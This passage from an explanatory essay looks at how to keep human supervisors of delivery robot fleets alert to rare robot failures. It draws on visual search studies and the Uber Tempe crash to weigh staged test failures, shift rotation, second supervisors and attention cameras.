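In earlier work, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Because this comparison was with another safeguard, inserting test cases could still be better than having no safeguard.

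For the invented team, two staged failures an hour at 20 seconds each would take about 1% of the supervisor's time. Staging them realistically is harder, because if the software replaces a robot's live video with a recorded failure, the supervisor can't see what that robot is really doing. The company could instead replace the feed of a robot parked at a depot, provided the supervisor doesn't know which robot is parked.

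The staged failures also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the staged searches. A supervisor who practises on robots that miss bicycles may get no better at noticing a robot that mistakes wet concrete for pavement. None of the studies described here tested staged failures with a robot team, and Becker's students had a real target in one of every ten searches, far more often than a delivery robot fails.

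### Shorter watches and a second person

After the crash, Uber limited its drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a required break after two. The old rules had allowed up to four and a half hours without a break. If detection drops within half an hour, a break after two hours still comes late. It wouldn't have helped in Tempe, where the driver had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes.

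Supervisors could instead take turns every 30 minutes and spend the time between watches on other work, such as reviewing recordings or helping robots that are stuck. If the company has enough of that work, the main drawback is the handover. Spending two minutes explaining what ten robots are doing would use about 7% of each half-hour, and the new supervisor would still know less about them than the one who had just left. The outdoor trial and the interruption study can't show whether rotation helps enough to justify the handovers, because their sessions lasted only a few minutes.

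Uber also brought back a second person in its test cars. Until about five months before the crash, one person had watched the road while another took notes. The company then gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. A second supervisor for the invented team would cost another $30 an hour at the wage assumed earlier, and each supervisor might rely on the other to watch. Experiments on rare targets have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the effect of rarity.

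A cheaper measure is the camera that Uber installed to monitor its drivers' attention. When a driver looks away from the road for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a manager. The camera would have detected the glances at the phone in Tempe. It can't detect that a supervisor is looking at the right screen but thinking about something else, and each chime for a harmless glance is another false alarm.

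### Counting what supervisors miss

A company notices straight away when robots brake or stop needlessly, because this slows deliveries and annoys customers. A fall in the supervisor's readiness is much harder to notice. The ten robots really fail about 16 times in a month of 160 working hours. If she catches 90% of those failures, she misses one or two, and if she catches only 80%, she misses about three, which is too small a difference to tell from bad luck.

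Staged failures would give the company a usable measure of the supervisor's watchfulness. At two an hour, she would see 320 in the same month, and the same decline would raise her misses from about 32 to 64. The company could then remove a group of false alarms and find out within weeks whether she had become less watchful. The measure would overstate her watchfulness if she learned to recognise the staged cases, and it would leave out any kind of failure that nobody had thought to stage. To find those, someone would still have to review recordings of ordinary deliveries in which neither the robot nor the supervisor reported a problem.
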